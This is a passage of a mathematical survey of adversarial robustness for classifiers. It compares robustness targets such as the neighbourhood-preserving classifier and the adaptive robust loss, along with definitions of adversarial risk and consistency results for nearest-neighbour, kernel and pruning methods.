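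Requiring closed regions, as the earlier version did, would not usefully repair the theorem. Closed regions containing $V_{(0,0)}$ and $V_{(0,1)}$ would share the border point $(0,0.5)$, so no classifier could be astute over both. But the regions $V_x$ are open, so they would not meet the requirement either. If we shrink them a little to make them closed, they are again strictly contained in half-planes, the lower one moved slightly down and the upper one slightly up.

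Something close to the intended claim is true. Suppose that a classifier $f$ has Bayes accuracy over regions that contain $V_x$ at every input, and that finitely many inputs occur. If a point $z$ is strictly nearer to some input $x$ than to every input with the opposite label or with $\eta=\frac12$, then $z$ is in $V_x$, so $f$ must give $z$ the Bayes label of $x$, as $h$ does. So $f$ and $h$ can differ only at the remaining points, which are border points if no input has $\eta=\frac12$. The argument extends to other distributions if $\eta$ is continuous, because nearby inputs then have the same label and nearly the same region.

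So robustness on the regions $V_x$ determines the classifier almost completely, and more fully than robustness at a fixed radius does. It also shows that we can correct the theorem by replacing $V_x$ with the union of the regions of all inputs that have the same label as $x$. In the four-point example, these unions are the two half-planes. Apart from border points, no classifier with Bayes accuracy can be robust on regions that extend beyond these unions, because any point outside one union belongs to the union for the other label.

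A version of the claim about the robustness radius is also true. If the smallest class distance is attained by two inputs and neither has $\eta=\frac12$, no classifier with Bayes accuracy can have a larger radius than $h$ at every input. For any such classifier, the radii at these two inputs add up to at most the distance between them, and under $h$ each radius is half that distance.

But another classifier can have a larger robustness radius than $h$ at some inputs and an equal or larger one at the others. For example, if the inputs 0 and 11 are positive and 10 is negative, the borders of $h$ are at 5 and 10.5, and its robustness radii at 0, 10 and 11 are 5, 0.5 and 0.5. Moving the first border to 9 raises the radius at 0 to 9. The radii at 10 and 11 stay at 0.5, because the border at 10.5 is still the closest to both.

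Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe $h$ as a local maximum of robustness among classifiers with Bayes accuracy. This does not hold if robustness means the radius, since moving the first border even slightly to the right increases the radius. The move does shrink the region around 10 on its left side, which matters if an attacker can push inputs only to the left, but an attacker who can push them both ways will use the nearer border.

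### Where the classes meet

The regions adapt to the data, and for this reason the accuracy theorem promises no particular amount of robustness. When inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and $\eta(x)=x$, the region of an input $x$ below one half is

$$V_x=\big(-\infty,\ \tfrac12(x+\tfrac12)\big),$$

which reaches halfway to the border. For the input 0.3 it ends at 0.4, and for 0.49 it ends at 0.495. As $x$ approaches one half, the protected distance on that side shrinks to zero. The astuteness over these regions is 0.75, the same as the Bayes accuracy, but at a fixed radius of 0.1 the astuteness of the same classifier is 0.64.

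Whenever the data fill the whole space, every point is in the support, so $h$ is the Bayes classifier and has all of the Bayes classifier's weaknesses. On the earlier data with oscillating labels, for instance, the astuteness of $h$ over the regions $V_x$ equals the Bayes accuracy, but its astuteness at radius 0.1 is zero. In the example with a thin strip, $h$ keeps the strip.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri intend the regions to shrink, since they want robustness only where it does not reduce accuracy. This makes sense when labels are certain, because a perturbation that reaches a genuine input of the other class changes the right answer. Kim and colleagues exclude such attacks for the same reason. In the thin strip, though, both labels are almost equally likely for the competing inputs, so preserving the better guess gains little accuracy and, under most views of the attacker, gives up far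 too much robustness. The objection is therefore strongest where $\eta$ is close to one half.

### Rare clusters

The definition of $h$ depends on which inputs can occur, but not on how often they occur, so a cluster with low probability counts as much as one with high probability. The table uses the three-input example again, with radius 1. The probability of the positive input 0 is fixed at 0.6, and the negative inputs 1 and 5 share the remaining 0.4.

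| Probability of the input 1 | Border of $h$ | Robustness radius of $h$ at 0 | Astuteness of $h$ | Best astuteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

If the probability of the input 1 falls from 0.001 to 0, the astuteness of $h$ jumps from 0.399 to 1. A probability of one in a billion would lower it just as one in a thousand does. At probability 0.001, classifying this rare input correctly gives $h$ accuracy 1, compared with 0.999 for the r-optimal classifier. But the r-optimal classifier is right more often once an attacker perturbs more than about one input in 600.

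The best astuteness cannot jump like this. Define the *total variation* between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. For a fixed classifier, being correct under every perturbation is an event, so its probability changes by at most the total variation when we replace one distribution by the other. This holds for every classifier, and so it holds for the maximum:

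$$\Big|\max_f A_r(f,\mathcal D)-\max_f A_r(f,\mathcal D')\Big|\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal D,\mathcal D').$$

Moving 0.001 of the probability from 1 to 5 changes the best astuteness by exactly 0.001. The inequality limits the change in this score, but the r-optimal classifier can still change abruptly. If two oppositely labelled inputs are one unit apart and have probabilities 0.501 and 0.499, an r-optimal classifier at $r=1$ gives both the label of the first. If 0.002 of the probability moves from the first input to the second, it gives both the label of the second.

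Measurement errors can create rare clusters where no genuine data lie. In the running example, suppose that errors place a small share $\varepsilon$ of the examples in the gap between 0.25 and 0.5, with label $-1$. For any positive $\varepsilon$, the border of $h$ moves from 0.375 to 0.25, and the positive inputs next to it lose all their robustness on that side. The astuteness of $h$ at radius 0.1 drops from 1 to about 0.8, whereas the best possible astuteness drops by at most $\varepsilon$. Errors that flip a minority of the labels at existing inputs do not change $h$, because the Bayes labels stay the same.

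Rare inputs are sometimes the ones that matter. If the input 1 stands for an uncommon disease, the r-optimal classifier misses every case of it despite its high astuteness. A classifier that ignored all clusters below some size would make the same choice, regardless of which clusters are important. The importance of some rare inputs is a reason to give certain errors more weight, but not to give every error on the support infinite weight. In the example, allowing an accuracy loss of 0.001 would restore a robustness radius of 2.5 at the input 0.

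A finite sample may also miss the cluster. With 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that none comes from the input with probability 0.001. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule places its border at 2.5 if the sample misses this input and at 0.5 if the sample includes it. Whether 60% of the inputs are robust at radius 1 therefore depends on whether the sample includes this one rare input.

### The choice of distance

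Since $h$ copies the label of the nearest point of the support, it also depends on the choice of distance. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* compares the Euclidean distance with the largest change in any coordinate, for two classes on concentric spheres. The most robust boundary for the Euclidean distance is a sphere halfway between the two. The most robust boundary for the largest change in any coordinate has a different shape, so in general no single boundary is the most robust for both distances.

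The difference can be large in high dimensions. Let the positive inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and the negative ones on a sphere of radius 3 with the same centre, in 100 dimensions. The Euclidean border is at distance 2 from the centre in every direction. If we instead measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, a point on a coordinate axis at distance $t$ from the centre is $t-1$ from the inner sphere, and its distance $s$ from the outer sphere satisfies $(t+s)^2+99s^2=9$. The border crosses the axis where the two distances are equal, so $s=t-1$ and $t\approx1.26$. A positive input on that axis is only 0.26 from this border in Euclidean distance, but 1 from the Euclidean border.

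The r-optimal classifier also depends on the choice of distance, because the attacker's budget is measured with it. But the distance only determines which points an attacker can reach, and someone who knows the threat can often say whether a small change is possible. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier compares distances of any size. It labels an image of random noise by whether the nearest dog or the nearest cat is closer, and differences between pixel values are a poor way to decide that. The label of such an image does not affect accuracy, though, and any classifier has to give it one.

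Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri leave open whether another formulation could balance robustness and accuracy better than their target for all kinds of distributions, and still be one that an algorithm can reach.

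## Can the robustness requirement itself be made local?

At a fixed radius, astuteness penalises even the neighbourhood-preserving classifier wherever the classes lie close together. Chowdhury and Urner therefore change the score as well as the ideal classifier. In a 2021 preprint and a 2022 follow-up paper, they propose an *adaptive robust loss*, which requires more robustness at inputs far from the other class and less at inputs near it.

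### When accuracy and astuteness are compatible

On some data, such as the earlier example of three inputs on a line with $r=1$, no learning rule can approach both the Bayes accuracy and the best astuteness. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the best astuteness equals the Bayes accuracy if and only if some Bayes classifier is constant on the ball of radius $r$ around almost every input. Otherwise, every Bayes classifier loses astuteness near its decision boundary, where it would be right at least half of the time without an attack, and every other classifier is below the Bayes accuracy even without an attack.

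The *margin rate* $\Phi(r)$ measures how far a distribution is from meeting this condition. It is the probability that an input lies within $r$ of the border of a particular Bayes classifier. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and $\eta(x)=x$, the border is at 0.5 and $\Phi(r)=2r$ for $r \le 0.5$.

Bayes classifiers can have different borders outside the support, so Chowdhury and Urner choose one, the *margin-canonical Bayes classifier* $m$. It keeps the Bayes label on the support and gives any other point the label of the class whose part of the support is nearer. Ties can go either way.

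### The adaptive robust loss

For a classifier $f$, let $B^f(x)$ be the largest ball around $x$ on which $f$ is constant. The adaptive robust loss is

$$\ell^{ar}(f,x,y)=1\ \text{ if } f(x)\ne y\ \text{ or }\ B^m(x)\not\subseteq B^f(x),\qquad \ell^{ar}(f,x,y)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

In Euclidean space, this means that $f$ must be correct at $x$ and have a robustness radius there at least as large as that of $m$. The classifier $m$ meets the robustness condition everywhere, so its average loss is the Bayes error. No classifier has a lower loss, because the adaptive loss is never below the ordinary error. Accuracy and robustness therefore no longer conflict.

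In the earlier example with three inputs, 0 has label $+1$ and probability 0.6, 1 has label $-1$ and probability 0.1, and 5 has label $-1$ and probability 0.3. The border of $m$ is at 0.5, so the loss requires a radius of 0.5 at 0 and 1 and a radius of 4.5 at 5.

On these data, $m$ is the neighbourhood-preserving classifier of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, and in general the two classifiers differ only in special cases. One is the earlier example in which only the rational numbers have label $+1$. There the neighbourhood-preserving classifier has accuracy 0, while $m$ keeps the Bayes labels on the support and has accuracy 1. Chowdhury and Urner also assume that inputs with $\eta=\frac12$ have probability zero, while Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri allow such inputs and label them $+1$.

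The robustness requirements differ more. Around the input 5, the adaptive loss covers the interval from 0.5 to 9.5, but the neighbourhood-preserving region is everything to the right of 2.5. The adaptive loss's three balls do not constrain the label below $-0.5$ or above 9.5, while the three neighbourhood-preserving regions determine the label of every point except 0.5.

### Estimating the requirement from a sample

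A loss function should be computable from the classifier, the input and the label. The adaptive robust loss also depends on $m$, which depends on the unknown distribution. A sample alone is not enough to determine how far an input is from the border of $m$.

Chowdhury and Urner therefore replace it with an estimate. For each example $(x_i,y_i)$ in a sample $S$, let $\rho_S(x_i,y_i)$ be the distance from $x_i$ to the nearest example in $S$ with a different label. The classifier must predict $y_i$ on the whole ball of radius $c\,\rho_S(x_i,y_i)$ around $x_i$, for a constant $c$. The *empirical adaptive robust loss* is the share of examples where it fails to do so. With $c\le\frac12$, the balls around differently labelled examples cannot overlap, because neither radius exceeds half the distance between them.

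If the sample contains all three inputs of the example, the radii at $c=\frac12$ are 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. At the input 5, the estimate requires less robustness than the full loss does, because it does not account for the input 1 also pushing the border away. If the sample misses the input 1, the radius at 0 grows to 2.5, and its ball contains the missing input and gives it the wrong label.

The estimate fails when labels are noisy. Suppose we draw 1,000 examples from the running picture, where positive inputs lie between 0 and 0.25 and negative ones between 0.5 and 1, and flip each label with probability 0.1. About 50 of the 500 examples on the left will have the label $-1$. A positive example there is on average about 0.0025 from one of them, so its ball has a radius of about 0.001. The border of $m$ is still at 0.375, so the full loss requires a radius of 0.175 at the input 0.2. With more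 data the radii shrink to zero, and the empirical loss approaches the ordinary error rate.

### Adding random points near the training examples

Checking a classifier on a whole ball is difficult, so Chowdhury and Urner suggest testing it at random points from the ball. They also train on such points, giving each the label of the example at the centre. They conjecture that any consistent learning rule stays consistent after this augmentation if $c\le\frac12$. They prove this for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule when the labels are certain and the inputs lie in the $d$-dimensional unit cube.

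The proof uses the whole balls as training data, with $c=\frac12$. Let $r$ be the largest radius with $\Phi(r)\le\varepsilon$, and cut the cube into cells of diameter $r/3$. With enough examples, the cells that contain no example have total probability at most $\varepsilon$. Every input $x$ outside those cells shares a cell with an example $x_i$. If some example in the cell has a different label from $x$, then $x$ is within $r/3$ of the other class.

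Otherwise, the rule can err only if the ball around some oppositely labelled example $x_j$ is at least as near to $x$ as the ball around $x_i$, and therefore within $r/3$ of $x$. The radius of the ball around $x_j$ is at most half the distance from $x_i$ to $x_j$, so by the triangle inequality it is at most $2r/3$. Hence $x_j$ is within $r$ of $x$. These errors therefore all occur within $r$ of the border, a region with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

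The total error is at most $2\varepsilon$, not $\varepsilon$ as the theorem states, with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{3^d\,d^{d/2}}{e\,\varepsilon\,\delta\,r^d}.$$

If the inputs are uniform and the border is flat and halfway across the cube, then $r=\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 17,700 examples in one dimension and 4.2 million in two.

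The argument requires a correctly labelled training point close to $x$. It also works for random points if the original examples stay in the training set, but the paper's definition of the augmented set excludes them. The theorem concerns only accuracy, so it does not show that the rule approaches the lowest possible adaptive robust loss. It also cannot extend to noisy labels, because the 1-nearest-neighbour rule is not consistent with such labels even without augmentation.

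The extra points can help neural networks more, because ordinary training does little to keep their border away from the data. In 2021 Chowdhury and Urner trained small networks on 1,000 points from each of five two-dimensional shapes. They added four random points per example, either within a fixed radius or within two thirds of the distance to the other class. On a pair of wave-shaped curves, the adaptive radius cut the error from 10.4% to 3.8%, and the best fixed radius cut it to 7.1%. The adaptive robust loss fell from 0.288 to 0.140 with the adaptive radius and to 0.169 with that fixed radius.

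The results on six small real datasets were less clear. The adaptive radius had the lowest or joint-lowest error on all six, but the lowest adaptive robust loss on only two. On the heart disease and Parkinson's data, its adaptive robust loss was higher than that of a network trained without any added points. Some test sets were tiny. The error rates for the immunotherapy data are all multiples of 1/27, so the adaptive network's 7.4% means two mistakes. The losses were estimated from ten random points per ball, and a real attack would probably have found more failures.

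### Has the right answer changed?

Another way to make the requirement local is to ask what the right label of the perturbed input is. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in the literature by what they compare with the prediction $f(x')$ at a perturbed input $x'$. Let $c(x)$ now stand for the true label of $x$.

- *Prediction change*: the attack succeeds if $f(x')\ne f(x)$.
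- *Corrupted instance*: it succeeds if $f(x')\ne c(x)$.
- *Error region*: it succeeds if $f(x')\ne c(x')$.

When labels are certain, the corrupted-instance risk is one minus astuteness. All three definitions agree if $f$ is correct on every unperturbed input and no perturbation changes the true label. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the corrupted-instance risk *constant-in-the-ball* and the error-region risk *exact-in-the-ball*. They prefer the exact version because the true labelling always has an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0 but can have a high constant-in-the-ball risk. For example, if bit strings are labelled by whether their number of ones is odd, flipping any bit changes the label, so the true labelling has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 at every radius of at least one bit.

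*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) uses a *base classifier* $g$, such as human judgement, in place of the true label. Perturbing $x$ to $x'$ counts as adversarial only if $f$ agrees with $g$ at $x$, $g$ gives $x$ and $x'$ the same label, and $f$ gives $x'$ a different one. An error at the unperturbed input counts as an ordinary error. The paper adds the two kinds of error, with a weight $\lambda$ on the adversarial ones.

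The three inputs show how much these scores can differ. The table lists errors at radius 1, so lower is better. The true labels and the base classifier both switch from $+1$ to $-1$ at 0.5, and $\lambda=1$.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | One minus astuteness | Prediction change | Error region | Suggala and colleagues | Adaptive robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ up to 0.5, then $-1$ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
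| $+1$ up to 3, then $-1$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| $+1$ up to 0.5, $-1$ up to 1.5, $+1$ up to 4.5, then $-1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Under the error-region definition, the r-optimal classifier with its border at 3 fails at 0 as well as at 1, because an attacker can move 0 to 0.8, where the true label is $-1$ and the classifier still predicts $+1$. The classifier with its border at 0.5 gives the right label everywhere, but its astuteness is much lower. The third classifier is accurate but has a needless $+1$ region between 1.5 and 4.5, which worsens every score except the ordinary error.

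### What the redefinitions leave unsettled

Suggala and colleagues prove that, if $g$ is a Bayes classifier, every minimiser of their combined error is also a Bayes classifier for any weight $\lambda$. Under the usual definition, this holds only if some Bayes classifier is constant within the attack radius of almost every input. Otherwise, a large enough $\lambda$ leads to minimisers that are not Bayes classifiers. They cite a user study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter which suggests that CIFAR-10 photographs fail this condition for changes of more than 0.1 per colour value. Typical attacks in research allow about 0.03.

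The new definition removes the conflict by construction, but it still requires a choice of $g$ outside the support. Suppose $g$ is the neighbourhood-preserving classifier, only finitely many inputs occur, and none has $\eta=\frac12$. Then the minimisers are exactly the classifiers that agree with $g$ at every point within the attack radius of the data. Each such point takes its label under $g$ from its nearest input, which is within the attack radius, so any disagreement with $g$ there counts as an adversarial error.

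The choice of $g$ matters most when the data occupy only a few dimensions. Suggala and colleagues prove that, on such data, ordinary training by gradient descent can produce a linear classifier that reaches the Bayes accuracy but that an attacker can fool on at least 95% of inputs. The attacker changes every coordinate, and the change needed per coordinate shrinks as the number of dimensions the data do not occupy grows.

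Gourdeau and colleagues give an example where no amount of data determines the correct labels of some perturbed inputs. Suppose the label of a string of bits is either its first bit or its second, and the first two bits are always equal in the data. Both rules fit every sample. An attacker who flips one of the two bits produces an input on which the rules disagree, so any learned classifier has an exact-in-the-ball risk of at least one half under one of them. Labelling by the nearest data point does not help, because a string starting with 10 is one flip away from data of each class.

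Even a small error can make a classifier fragile under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues show that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of uniformly random strings of $n$ bits, then for large $n$ an attacker who can flip about $1.17\sqrt n$ bits can raise its error to at least 50%. With 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips. The attack works because at least half of all strings lie within that distance of a misclassified string, however the errors are arranged. The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors.

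A further objection is that the true label may depend on more than the perturbed input. If a fraudster edits a fake invoice until it matches a genuine one, the invoice is still fake. The error-region definition treats "genuine" as the right label, but a bank would want "fake". Astuteness fits this case better, although no classifier that sees only the invoice can label both the genuine invoice and the edited fake correctly. The error-region definition is the natural one when people judge the perturbed input itself, as with an image of a digit that someone has redrawn as another digit.

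Pang et al. (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, apply a similar idea to predicted probabilities. They argue that a robust model should be *locally equivariant*, meaning that its output changes with the data's label probabilities as the input moves. A model trained for constant output would have to ignore those changes. Their models ranked at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard at the time.

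### Training neural networks with a radius for each example

Adversarial training usually fixes one radius for all examples. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, instead use each example's *margin*, the distance from the example to the network's current decision border. Their objective is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\{0,\ d_{\max}-d_i\}\ +\ \beta\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}J_j,$$

where $d_i$ is the margin of a correctly classified example, $J_j$ is an ordinary training loss and $\beta$ is a weight. Margins above the cap $d_{\max}$ earn nothing further.

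The margin is hard to differentiate because it is the solution of an optimisation problem that changes with the network. Ding and colleagues prove that reducing the loss at the nearest misclassified perturbation moves the decision boundary away from the example. They approximate that perturbation by running a standard attack, then searching along its direction for the point where the prediction changes. Training with a fixed radius maximises a lower bound on an example's margin if the radius is smaller than the margin, and an upper bound if it is larger.

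On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they reported higher average accuracy across a range of attack sizes than with fixed-radius adversarial training. They also matched the best fixed-radius models without tuning the radius.

*CAT* (2020), short for customised adversarial training, also sets a radius for each example during training. According to *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024), this is the smallest radius at which an attack changes the network's prediction. CAT also softens the training label by an amount that depends on the radius, since full confidence may be unjustified for a heavily perturbed input. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) lists two related methods, one that updates each radius during training and one that stops each attack as soon as it fools the network. It notes that none of these works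 had analysed in detail how individual radii affect training.

*Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) criticises MMA and CAT for using perturbations that barely cross the decision boundary. Its own method, designed for data with few labels, uses the strongest perturbation for which a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by no more than a threshold. Some of these training perturbations exceed the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value.

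These methods measure distance to the network's border, whereas Chowdhury and Urner measure distance to the nearest example of another class. A misplaced border therefore affects the radii in MMA and CAT but not those in Chowdhury and Urner's augmentation.

None of the per-example methods appears to have a proven limit classifier. For MMA, the stated objective shows that the limit is not the neighbourhood-preserving classifier in general. In the three-input example with $d_{\max}=1$, suppose that a classifier labels all three inputs correctly and has its border at $b$, between 0 and 1. The average loss is

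$$0.6(1-b)+0.1\,b=0.6-0.5\,b,$$

which falls as the border approaches the input 1. The more common input gets nearly all of the available margin and the rare one almost none, while the neighbourhood-preserving classifier splits the distance equally. With $d_{\max}=0.5$, the border at 0.5 is optimal because both inputs reach the cap. In practice MMA minimises a smooth substitute for this objective, which may behave differently.

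Theory for a fixed radius is more developed. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* identifies when minimising a convex substitute loss leads to the best astuteness. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) bounds how far a classifier's astuteness can fall below the best possible, given how nearly the classifier minimises the substitute loss. Both results compare a classifier with the r-optimal one at a radius chosen in advance, so they do not cover radii that change with the network during training.

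## Which learning rules reach each target, and what do they need?

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri worked out which of nearest neighbours, kernel classifiers and histograms approach the r-optimal classifier (2020) and which approach the neighbourhood-preserving classifier (2021). Less is known about what neural networks trained with a radius for each example approach.

### What counts as reaching a target

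In the 2020 paper, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a learning rule $M$ *r-consistent* if, for every distribution $\mathcal D$, all $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and every $\gamma$ between 0 and $r$, there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample $S$,

$$A_{r-\gamma}(M(S),\mathcal D)\ \ge\ \max_f A_r(f,\mathcal D)-\varepsilon.$$

The definition compares astuteness rather than classifiers because there can be many r-optimal classifiers. It allows a slack $\gamma$ because a learning rule cannot place a border exactly from a finite sample. For example, suppose positive inputs lie evenly along a line segment in the plane and negative inputs along a parallel segment at distance $2r$. If the attacker can move inputs by any distance below $r$, a straight border halfway between the segments makes the classifier astute at every input.

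The border of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule is slightly jagged. Directly opposite a positive input, it lies on the near side of the middle whenever the nearest negative training point, measured along the segment, is closer than the nearest positive one. This happens half the time, so at least about half of the inputs have a robustness radius just below $r$, however large the sample is. But the border approaches the middle as the sample grows, so the astuteness at any radius $r-\gamma$ approaches 1.

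The 2021 definition has a similar slack, a factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the neighbourhood-preserving regions. For an input $x$ with Bayes label $+1$,

$$V_x^\kappa=\{z:\ d(z,x)<\kappa\, d(z,\,X^-\cup X^0)\},$$

where $X^-$ and $X^0$ are the points of the support with $\eta$ below and equal to one half. A rule is *neighbourhood-consistent* if, for every $\kappa$ below 1, its astuteness over these regions approaches the Bayes accuracy. In the running picture, with positive inputs up to 0.25 and negative ones from 0.5, the full region of the input 0.2 is everything below 0.35. At $\kappa=0.9$ it runs from $-2.5$ to about 0.342, and at $\kappa=0.5$ from $-0.1$ to 0.3. Shrinking the region keeps it away from the border and also makes it bounded.

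On r-separated data, a neighbourhood-consistent rule is also r-consistent. The region $V_x^\kappa$ contains every point closer to $x$ than $\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}$ times the distance from $x$ to the nearest other class. That distance is at least $2r$, so at $\kappa=0.9$ the region contains every point within about $0.95r$ of $x$, and this radius approaches $r$ as $\kappa$ approaches 1. On other data the two properties can conflict because their targets differ.

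### From a random input to a whole region

Stone's theorem gives three conditions under which the accuracy of a weight function approaches the Bayes accuracy. For a random input $X$:

1. There is a constant $c$ such that $\mathbb E[\sum_i w_i(X)f(x_i)]\le c\,\mathbb E[f(X)]$ for every non-negative function $f$ with a finite mean. This stops the weights from favouring unrepresentative training points.
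2. The expected total weight of training points further than $a$ from $X$ tends to zero, for every $a>0$. This is locality.
3. The expected largest single weight tends to zero. This is precision.

All three concern the vote at $X$ itself, but an attacker chooses where the vote takes place. For r-separated data, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that a stronger version of locality is enough for r-consistency. For all $0<a<b$, they require

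$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{x'\in B(X,a)}\ \sum_i w_i(x')\,\mathbf 1[d(x_i,x')>b]\Big]=0.$$

Because of the supremum, distant training points must have almost no weight even after an attacker moves $X$ to the worst point $x'$ within distance $a$. To see why this suffices, take $a=r-\gamma$ and $b=r$. Training points with the wrong label are more than $2r$ from $X$, so they are more than $r+\gamma$ from $x'$, and their total weight vanishes. Stone's other two conditions are unnecessary because r-separated data have no noisy labels to average out.

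The $k_n$-nearest-neighbour rule satisfies the condition whenever $k_n/n$ tends to zero, so a single neighbour is enough. With enough data, a tiny ball around a typical input contains at least $k_n$ training points, so the $k_n$ nearest neighbours of any $x'$ within $r-\gamma$ of the input all lie within $r$ of $x'$. The histogram classifier fails the condition because of its empty cells, so its astuteness in the running picture stays at 0.8 at radius 0.1, although 1 is possible.

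For kernel classifiers, the 2020 paper requires the bandwidth $h_n$ to tend to zero and, for every $c>1$, $K(cx)/K(x)$ to tend to zero as $x$ grows. The Gaussian kernel and other kernels that fall faster than any power of the distance satisfy the second condition. With such a kernel, shrinking the bandwidth makes the nearest training points outweigh all the others, however many there are.

A kernel with a heavy tail, such as $K(x)=1/(1+x^2)$, can put the border closer to the less probable input, even as the bandwidth shrinks to 0. Suppose the input $-1$ has label $-1$ and probability 0.1, and the input 1 has label $+1$ and probability 0.9. When the bandwidth is small, the total weights of the two groups of training points at a point between them, at distance $s$ from $-1$, are approximately proportional to $0.1/s^2$ and $0.9/(2-s)^2$. These are equal at $s=0.5$, so the border approaches $-0.5$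 instead of 0. The classifier has accuracy 1, but at radius 0.6 its astuteness is 0.9 instead of 1.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri make this point on the same data with a different kernel, which stops falling at 0.2 bandwidths. Their example does not work as printed. Distant training points keep 96% of the full weight, so even at the input $-1$ the positive points outweigh the negative ones by about 0.86 to 0.1. The rule is fragile there, but it is also not consistent.

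### Pruning the training set

Most data are not r-separated, so Yang and colleagues make the training sample r-separated before training on it. Their method, adversarial pruning, removes the fewest training examples needed to leave no two examples with different labels within $2r$ of each other. The removed examples form a minimum vertex cover of a graph with one node for each example, as in the earlier graph problem.

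With two labels, the maximum flow that solved the earlier problem becomes a largest *matching*, the largest set of conflicting pairs that share no example. The smallest cover has as many examples as this matching has pairs. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds the matching in time proportional to $m\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples and $m$ conflicting pairs.

For example, a sample of 20 in the proportions of the earlier four-node example contains 7 positive examples at 0, 6 negative and 2 positive ones at 0.15, and 5 negative ones at 0.3. At $r=0.1$, we can match the 6 negative examples at 0.15 with positive ones at 0, and the 2 positive examples at 0.15 with negative ones at 0.3. Pruning must remove at least one example from each of these 8 pairs, and removing the 8 examples at 0.15 is enough. The remaining 12 examples are 60% of the sample, which equals the best astuteness on that distribution.

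Finding the largest separated subset is NP-hard with three or more labels, but a greedy algorithm removes at most twice as many examples as necessary. The algorithm still separates the classes, but the proof of r-consistency no longer applies because it relies on the largest subset's size.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that adversarial pruning followed by the $k_n$-nearest-neighbour rule is r-consistent if $k_n/n$ tends to zero.

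1. *The rule is astute at every example it keeps.* If an attacker moves a kept example by at most $r-\gamma$, the example's original position is still within $r-\gamma$, while every kept example with the other label is more than $r+\gamma$ away.
2. *It keeps enough examples.* No classifier is astute at two differently labelled examples at most $2r$ apart, so the examples where the r-optimal classifier is astute form a separated subset. The largest separated subset is at least as big. On a large sample, the learned classifier's astuteness is therefore at least about the best possible.
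3. *Astuteness on the sample carries over to new inputs.* Finitely many balls of radius $\gamma$ cover almost all of the probability. If the classifier is robust at one example in a ball, it is also robust throughout the ball at a radius smaller by $2\gamma$. With enough data, the share of each label in every union of balls is close to its probability.

A single neighbour is enough even with noisy labels because pruning replaces averaging over many neighbours. Where nine labels in ten are positive, pruning removes the negative examples because that discards the fewest, so the nearest remaining neighbour has the majority label. Without pruning, the astuteness of the same rule would tend to zero.

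The second step needs a space in which any two points have a midpoint, as in Euclidean space, although the paper states the theorem for a wider class of metric spaces. If a space consists of two points at distance 1 from each other, a classifier can be astute at both with $r=0.6$, but pruning would treat them as too close and remove one class. The theorem guarantees no accuracy beyond what astuteness implies. In the sample of 20, the border of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule falls exactly on the input 0.15, where pruning has removed all the examples. Depending on how the rule breaks the tie, its accuracy on the underlying distribution is 0.9 or 0.7.

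### Astuteness can converge when the pruned sample does not

Wang and colleagues avoided the largest separated subset because they considered it unstable even on large samples. The r-consistency proof shows that astuteness can converge even if the subset is unstable, because the proof depends only on the subset's size and not on which examples it contains.

Frank's example in which $\eta$ jumps from $\frac14$ to $\frac34$ at 0 shows both effects. At $r=0.2$, every border between $-0.2$ and 0.2 has astuteness 0.6. On a sample, pruning selects the border that keeps the most examples. As the border moves, gains and losses balance on average, so the number of examples kept behaves like a random walk without drift. The highest point of such a walk falls in the outer half of the interval about two thirds of the time.

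The border therefore never converges, even though the astuteness tends to 0.6. The accuracy does not converge either. It is 0.75 with the border at 0 and 0.70 with the border at 0.2 or $-0.2$, so two large samples from the same distribution can give noticeably different accuracies.

Always keeping the marked points, as Wang and colleagues do, would help here. In this example they are the positive points above 0.2 and the negative points below $-0.2$. If we also required a distance of at least $2r$ between differently labelled points, no point between $-0.2$ and 0.2 could stay, and the border would converge to 0. Astuteness would be the same and accuracy would be the highest possible. On other data, keeping the marked points can lower astuteness, because it ties the result to the Bayes classifier.

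### Why the number of neighbours must outgrow log n

Rules for the neighbourhood-preserving target don't use pruning, so the vote itself must average out noisy labels at every point in a region simultaneously. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) prove that $k_n$ of order $\log n$ is too small, using inputs uniform between 0 and 1 with $\eta(x)=x$.

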